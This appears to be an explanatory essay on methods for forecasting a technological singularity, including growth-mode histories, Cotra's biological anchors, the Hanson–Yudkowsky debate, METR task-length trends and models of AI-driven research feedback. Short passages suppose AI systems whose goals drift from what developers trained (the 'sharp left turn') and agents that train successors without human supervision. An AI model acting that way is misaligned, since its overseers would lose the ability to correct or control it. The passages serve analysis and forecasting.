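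Korotayev's formula for Modis's list, started from the Internet milestone of 1995, puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A supporter could match most of these dates to events. A neural network made a sudden advance in image recognition in 2012, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory open since 1859. But a skeptic could count all of these as one milestone, AI. Without a rule for what counts as a milestone, nobody can tell whether the formula is failing.

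S-curves have a poor forecasting record too, because early data barely constrain the ceiling. When Modis fitted one to world population since the time of Christ, it levelled off at 1.75 trillion in 2700, and he put the uncertainty at up to 75 per cent. In 2012 he thought the Internet rush was over for the time being, and that the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 to only 33 per cent in ten years. By 2025 nearly three quarters of the world's population was online. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, and each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's AI chips of 2024 has 104 billion.

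Modis has kept to his view. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he argues that complexity may now be at its historical peak, and compares its course with the bell-shaped rise and fall of population growth. The long record supports the claim that change has accelerated, even if memory exaggerates by how much, but it does not show whether the acceleration will continue.

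### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson, who had doubted Yudkowsky's ever-shorter doublings in 1998, divided growth into separate periods instead of fitting one smooth curve as von Foerster and Korotayev did. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of steady growth, which he called modes, each with its own doubling time. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue on the singularity, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

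| Mode | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | Human output | 224,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | Human output | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industry | Human output | about 15 years | 60 times |

Hanson inferred that another mode might follow, with a similar jump in speed. Dividing the world economy's doubling time of 15 years by 250 gives 22 days, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. He estimated that each of the earlier human modes had multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, and concluded that the next mode might begin within a century. He wrote that the evidence "weakly" supported this forecast.

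He also proposed a cause. Factories can build more factories quickly, but raising a worker takes about twenty years, so the supply of people limits how fast an economy can grow. If machines could do nearly all the work, the economy could produce workers as fast as it produces anything else. This loop, which Alexander also described, would matter even if there had never been a foraging mode. The estimate of the jump's size comes from the history, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

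The size of the jump comes from three speed-ups, and the first compares brains with economies, which are different quantities. The figures for early output are also mostly population estimates multiplied by guesses about income, so different curves can fit the same record. In 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BCE and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output, though he found that growth since the 1970s had been slower than his model predicted. World output still grows by about 3 per cent a year, doubling in about 23 years, so the next mode has not begun.

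Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, used the long-run growth record without fitting a date to it. He points out that even present growth cannot last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not have enough atoms. At 2 per cent a year, output would multiply by about 10⁷⁰ in 8,200 years. He concludes that we should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse rather than assume that the next centuries will resemble the last two. This claim is safer but less specific than Hanson's, because it predicts only that the present rate must end at some point.

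### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked when people could afford enough computation to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She knew roughly how much computation people could buy. To work out how much the training would need, she took several estimates based on brains and evolution, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

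The lowest anchor is a human lifetime of learning. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person learns for about a billion seconds (32 years), the total is 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor is the whole of evolution. Because most animals that have ever lived were tiny, Cotra multiplied about 10²¹ worm-like creatures by 10⁴ operations a second each and by a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds), which gives between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴² operations. A data centre performing 10²¹ operations a second would need hundreds of thousands of the best current chips, and would take about three trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

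She gave most of the weight to anchors in between. For some, she assumed a model that uses as much computation as a brain when it runs, and estimated the training it would need from the way existing models learn. The result depends heavily on the length of the tasks the model must learn, since it can practise a task that takes a minute far more often than one that takes a year. For another anchor, she treated the genome as what evolution trained, which gives about 10³³ operations.

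The lifetime anchor may be too low, because evolution has already shaped the brain a child learns with. The evolution anchor is probably far too high, because evolution worked through mutations, which are not guided as training is. The right number plausibly lies between them, but they differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and her median forecast was the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

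### Whether evolution's success is good evidence

The evolution anchor assumes that repeating evolution's work would also repeat its success. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned that assumption in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in a million, anyone who asks how likely it was must live on a planet where it arose. Evolution's success on Earth therefore does not show that success was likely. If the odds were one in a million, an engineer who copied evolution should expect to need a million times the computation, or 10⁴⁷ operations instead of 10⁴¹.

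Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this selection effect does not distort. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain, yet both lineages evolved large ones. People would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were unintelligent, so octopus intelligence is reasonable evidence that evolution can produce intelligence fairly readily. But this evidence covers only the abilities that octopuses have, and no animal besides humans has developed human language.

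The timing of evolution also provides evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter considered "hard steps", which are so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, their dates are scattered at random over the habitable period. With five such steps in 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years. The human line separated from the chimpanzees' only about six million years ago, and the probability of a given gap being that short is 1 − (1 − 0.006/5.5)⁵, or about half a per cent. The change from ape to human was therefore probably not a hard step. Hard steps may have come much earlier, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, but engineers who start with working computers do not have to repeat those.

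The answer also depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers think people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist, and on those theories intelligence evolves often. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the argument from evolution largely holds after all the corrections. Their conclusion supports the claim that engineers can build intelligent machines, but not any particular estimate of when they will do so or how many operations it will take.

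Naudé (2026) has since applied the idea of hard steps to economic history in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*. He assumes that there were six steps and uses a statistical test to place the start of the industrial revolution at about 1700. He argues that the economy then entered a growth spiral, like a cancer whose cells have acquired the necessary mutations, and that humanity entered a terminal phase. Because he assumes the number of steps, his argument has the same weakness as the milestone lists.

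### How the anchors have fared

Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. He cited Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power in the 1980s and expected machines of human ability by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that such estimates fail because machines do not use computation the way brains do. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he wrote, but nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the computation needed falls as designers learn more. He also recalled a joke that forecasts always place AI thirty years ahead, and 2050 was thirty years after Cotra's report.

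Alexander had defended part of the method in 2022, and he returned to it in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. He concludes that Cotra was right about much that her critics doubted. Progress did come from using more and more computation, and she forecast the growth of spending and the fall in chip prices quite closely. Her main error was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She assumed that better methods would make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the true figure was about 3 times, according to Epoch AI data that John Crox used in a 2025 review of a related model. Raw computation grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective computation, which combines the two, grew about 10.7-fold a year.

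Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition. It found that the best method of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than a network called AlexNet had needed in 2012 to reach the same score, which implies that the computation needed halved about every 16 months. She thought progress on transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could not measure it directly. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

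Small differences in annual growth rates compound quickly. The table starts from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and shows when effective computation would pass three of the anchors if the growth rate stayed constant.

| Anchor | Operations | Year passed at 10.7-fold growth | Year passed with Cotra's rate for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 2021 | 2021 |
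| The genome | 10³³ | 2030 | 2035 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2037 | 2047 |

Neither column is a forecast. To pass the evolution anchor in 2037, companies would need better algorithms and about five billion times the raw computation that trained GPT-3. Cotra's median was so late partly because she expected spending to slow once it took up a noticeable share of the economy. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, made the median ten years earlier.

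Developers have already passed the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times that anchor. The models of 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but they still cannot do everything that people learn to do in a lifetime. This is evidence that the lifetime anchor underestimates the computation needed to match people in all their work.

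The retrospective finds that the remaining anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. But Alexander describes this as a subjective impression, and anchors that span 17 powers of ten would be hard to contradict. Yudkowsky's objection holds up better in one respect, because the largest error came from what researchers discovered about training, which Cotra could not have learned from any measurement of brains or evolution. However, her emphasis on computation, which he thought misguided, identified the main cause of progress.

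In June 2026 Alexander gave his own forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He estimated a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. He based this mainly on how quickly the length of the tasks that AI can complete is growing, and did not use brain size or the history of life.

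## Forecasting a singularity without a precedent

If brains and evolution turn out to be poor guides to AI, forecasts of when a singularity will come would be affected least, because people could measure the events leading up to it as they happen. Forecasts of its form, such as whether one system pulls ahead within days or the whole economy speeds up over years, would be affected more. Nobody has measured a transition of this kind while living through it, so people who argue about it mostly rely on the rise of humans. The aftermath is hardest to forecast, because the systems that would shape it do not exist yet.

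### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of past cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped plan a textbook that his team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. He later distinguished the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, from the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases, called the reference class. Choosing a reference class is much harder for a singularity than for a textbook.

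Robin Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, used his past growth modes to forecast the singularity. If the next change were as gradual as the industrial revolution, he wrote, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from the trend, and could grow a millionfold in the two years after that. His estimate of the date depended on which eras he compared. By his count, the foraging economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven, while the industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so a new mode seemed overdue. But animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, a comparison that put the change at around 2075.

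Eliezer Yudkowsky objected the same month in a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A character called Plato argues that life and death resemble waking and sleeping, so the dead must live again. His opponent answers that life also resembles a candle, which burns out and does not relight itself the next day. Each can accuse the other of ignoring similar cases, and neither can settle which similarity matters. Yudkowsky thought the outside view worked for textbook projects because the same causes, optimism and unforeseen delays, operate in every case. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he added that a computer chip adds numbers because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because the chip resembles an abacus.

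The two men argued at length that November, in blog posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky accepted that engineers who understand every part can calculate a Moon rocket's path before anyone has flown one, and that past cases are the better guide to repeated tasks whose details nobody can calculate. But he held that both methods fail when the causes change. A forecaster can then only reason loosely about the new causes, and should trust a conclusion only if the arguments overwhelmingly favour it. He called this approach the weak inside view.

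Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced that doubling. He argued that progress should speed up if minds a million times faster designed the chips, but he would not say by how much. This method can therefore give the direction of a change but not its date. He had already told Hanson in 2005 that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive, according to *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky, 2005).

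Hanson (2008) replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. For example, colour and texture are useful for comparing a hammer with a mask as wall decorations, but someone who has to carry the hammer needs to know its weight and volume. He claimed that the useful features for understanding the creation of machine minds are those economists use to explain innovation and growth, and that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are alike in those features.

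One such feature is that most progress consists of many small improvements that spread from user to user. Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never outpaced the rest of the industry. Hanson estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the minds that made them.

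Yudkowsky later called such disputes "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he described a commenter who dismissed the singularity by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with changes in growth and expected another such change.

Hanson claimed less for his series than this dispute suggests. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it broke off, he put the probability that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he said he would count it a success if, at some point in the next century or so, growth changed to monthly doubling or faster and the change took no more than five years.

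Both men have since made mistakes that their methods help to explain. Yudkowsky's main example of a worthless surface resemblance was the neural network. He thought that resembling a brain made a network no more likely to think, just as being shaped like a little person would not make a computer more likely to walk. Neural networks became the basis of almost all advanced AI. They needed far more than the resemblance to succeed, since earthworms have neurons too. But the people who took the resemblance seriously had identified a feature that mattered, learning by changing the strength of connections, before anyone could prove that it would work. Hanson expected engineers to copy whole human brains before they could build AI directly. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his later view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because he saw the current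 boom as similar to earlier ones. None of the booms in that reference class had AI systems doing a growing share of AI research.

### The rise of humans

Yudkowsky did rely on one past case, the split between humans and chimpanzees from an ancestor that lived about six million years ago. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts and the same kinds of cell. Animal brains had already been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, so the changes since that ancestor were a small part of the whole, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He concluded that a modest improvement in a mind can bring enormous power, and that someone who looked only at what earlier animals had achieved would have had no warning.

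In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute extended the argument to the goals of AI systems. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people became clever enough to invent contraception. Soares expected the abilities of AI systems to increase suddenly in a similar way while the goals their developers had trained into them failed to keep up, which he called the sharp left turn.

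For this to apply to AI, the human jump must have come mainly from a change in the brain, and AI developers must be able to make a similar jump without first seeing a series of smaller gains. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected the comparison in 2023 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that learning is much faster than natural selection, which can adjust a species' genes only once per generation, while a brain adjusts itself throughout its waking life, over hundreds of millions of seconds. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once humans could pass on what they learned, knowledge began to accumulate.

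Pope argued that AI training has no such unused reserve. Developers adjust the network directly and save the result, so what it learns already accumulates. To recreate the human case, they would have to build a second learner inside the first, let it do billions of times more learning than the process that shaped it, and leave it unsupervised.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who later founded a research group on AI safety, gave another reason for doubt. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at technology or science, so their lack of both is weak evidence of how much ability a slightly smaller brain could have had. AI developers aim for useful abilities at every stage and should therefore see the intermediate gains.

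Archaeology supports Pope's emphasis on culture. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for roughly 96 per cent of its history people with brains about as large as ours lived by foraging. But no amount of teaching has given chimpanzees a culture like ours, so the brain mattered too. Three hundred thousand years is also a very short time for evolution, which fits Yudkowsky's point that evolution had to change little.

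Pope's premises describe how developers trained AI models when he wrote, and developers can change their methods. Agents that kept what they learned while working, and used it to train their successors without human supervision, would come much closer to the conditions he listed. The human case is therefore most useful for showing what to watch, such as how much a system learns outside human-supervised training and whether that learning accumulates.

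### What Vinge's critics thought they could know

In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay, and Vinge replied to them. Most objections concerned what would happen after the singularity. Nick Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superhuman intelligence would appear, and that nobody could predict what came next. The last could be false even if the others were true. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, whatever else it did. He also reasoned that its makers would choose its values, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict what kind of world it would work towards. He acknowledged that a mistake could give it unintended values, which is now a central worry in AI safety.

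The physicist Michael Nielsen thought people could identify things future technology cannot do, even without knowing how it will work. For example, in 1982 physicists used only laws known since the 1920s to prove that no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Max More, who led the Extropian movement, predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" because he thought a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower organisations.

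Hanson objected to Vinge's claim that humans would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they seem to have no abstract concepts, while people already have many concepts for describing minds. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, as in fog, rather than end abruptly at some point. He also argued that intelligence need not explode, because easy improvements come first and each later one is harder.

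Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found goals even a superhuman mind could not reach, and he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He suggested that a superhuman mind's conscious part might be no deeper than a person's but draw on far more unconscious processing, like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People might then understand what it decided without being able to work out how it reached the decision.

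Vinge also named signs that would show whether a singularity was coming. If programmers kept designing large systems step by step, he would bet against it. If the most powerful systems came from methods more like biology, whose results nobody could fully determine beforehand, he would expect it. He thought this might be clear within ten or fifteen years, and neural networks began to replace other methods in 2012, fourteen years later. His other signs were persistent unemployment caused by technology, and research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers. He could name these signs without a precedent because each follows from a view about what would cause the singularity.

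### Trends in what AI systems can do

One way to forecast without relying on biology is to measure AI systems and extend the trend. In March 2025 the research organisation METR published measurements of the longest software tasks that AI systems could complete half the time. It measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, the figure was about 50 minutes. Across successive models, the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months among the most recent ones.

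At the slower rate, the figure should have reached about 2.7 hours a year later, and at the faster rate about 6.7 hours. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14½ hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The plausible range was 6 to 98 hours, because the model could do so many of the tasks that few hard ones remained to show its limits. The figure had risen, as the trend implied, but faster, and the test was becoming less precise just as its results became more important.

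Measured trends are the best evidence on when a singularity might happen, as long as the forecaster says which level of ability would count as one. But they can miss behaviour that appears only at scale. METR tested agents one at a time on tasks that people had thought of in advance, and forecasters do not extrapolate behaviour they have not yet seen.

Older forecasts did not have such measurements. *How We're Predicting AI* analyses 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely and did no better than non-experts. Predictions tended to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them.

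### AI's share of AI research

Good's loop depends on how much AI systems contribute to building better ones. One measure of this is the share of research tasks that AI agents complete without help, but that share does not show how much faster research goes. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may choose harder ones as they come to trust the agents. The work left to people also limits how fast research can go. If agents did 50 per cent of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. A steady rise in the agents' share would therefore speed up research only modestly for a long time, and then very sharply. Forecasters can work this out by arithmetic, without a precedent, but they have to guess whether the last few per cent of the work will prove much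 harder than the rest.

### Models of feedback

Several groups have modelled the loop mathematically. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, asked whether better software alone could sustain the loop once AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

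If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times add up to a finite total, as in Yudkowsky's series of computer speeds. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. Hanson's argument that the easy improvements come first is in effect a claim that *r* is small.

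In 2024 Epoch AI estimated *r* from the history of several kinds of software, with wide margins of error. The table uses rounded values and an assumed first doubling time of four months.

| Value of *r* | Similar to Epoch AI's estimate for | Time for each doubling compared with the last | When the equation gives infinite progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A chess program | 19% longer | Never |
| 1.4 | Image recognition | 18% shorter | After 22 months |
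| 3.5 | Programs that solve logic puzzles | 39% shorter | After 10 months |

Nothing becomes infinite in practice, so a realistic model needs an upper limit, and nobody knows what that limit is. Davidson and Tom Houlden added one in August 2025, along with uncertainty about the other quantities. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

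These models are most useful for forecasting the form of a singularity. They show that a threshold exists and which measurements would show whether the world has crossed it. But they treat ability as a single quantity, so they cannot represent a new kind of behaviour, such as agents cooperating in a way their developers had not planned. They also assume that additional researchers can substitute for additional computing power, but researchers need computers to run experiments, and a shortage of chips could keep *r* low.

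### Small systems before large ones

Before it trained GPT-4, OpenAI trained similar models with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power and used them to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text. It also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models that used a thousandth of the computing power or less.

Trends in small models did not always predict the abilities of larger ones. In one test, models had to judge whether someone had been right to take a bet, given the odds at the time. They tended to judge by whether the bet had paid off, and this mistake became more common as models grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend and mostly answered correctly, whereas extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted more mistakes.

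Small groups of agents can be just as misleading. If De Marzo and colleagues had tested majority-following only in groups of ten, they might have concluded that agents agree easily at any group size. They found the limit on size by measuring how strongly agents followed the majority in groups of several sizes. Researchers can predict large systems from small studies if they know which quantity changes with size and can track it, but they cannot discover a mechanism that needs more agents, or more kinds of agent, than the study contains.

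### Physical limits

Of these methods, only physical limits apply equally well after a singularity, and they can rule out some forecasts. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Energy use could therefore double about 13 times before it matched all the sunlight, though waste heat would become a problem long before that. Hanson's millionfold growth requires about 20 doublings, so it could happen on Earth only if the economy produced more than a hundred times as much value from each unit of energy, or if people used a source other than the Sun.

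An economy could grow a thousandfold in two years without breaking any law of physics, but that would be far outside anything people have experienced. Physical limits also aren't enough to predict what a large network of agents will do, because a stable market, a price crash and a war can all use the same amount of energy.
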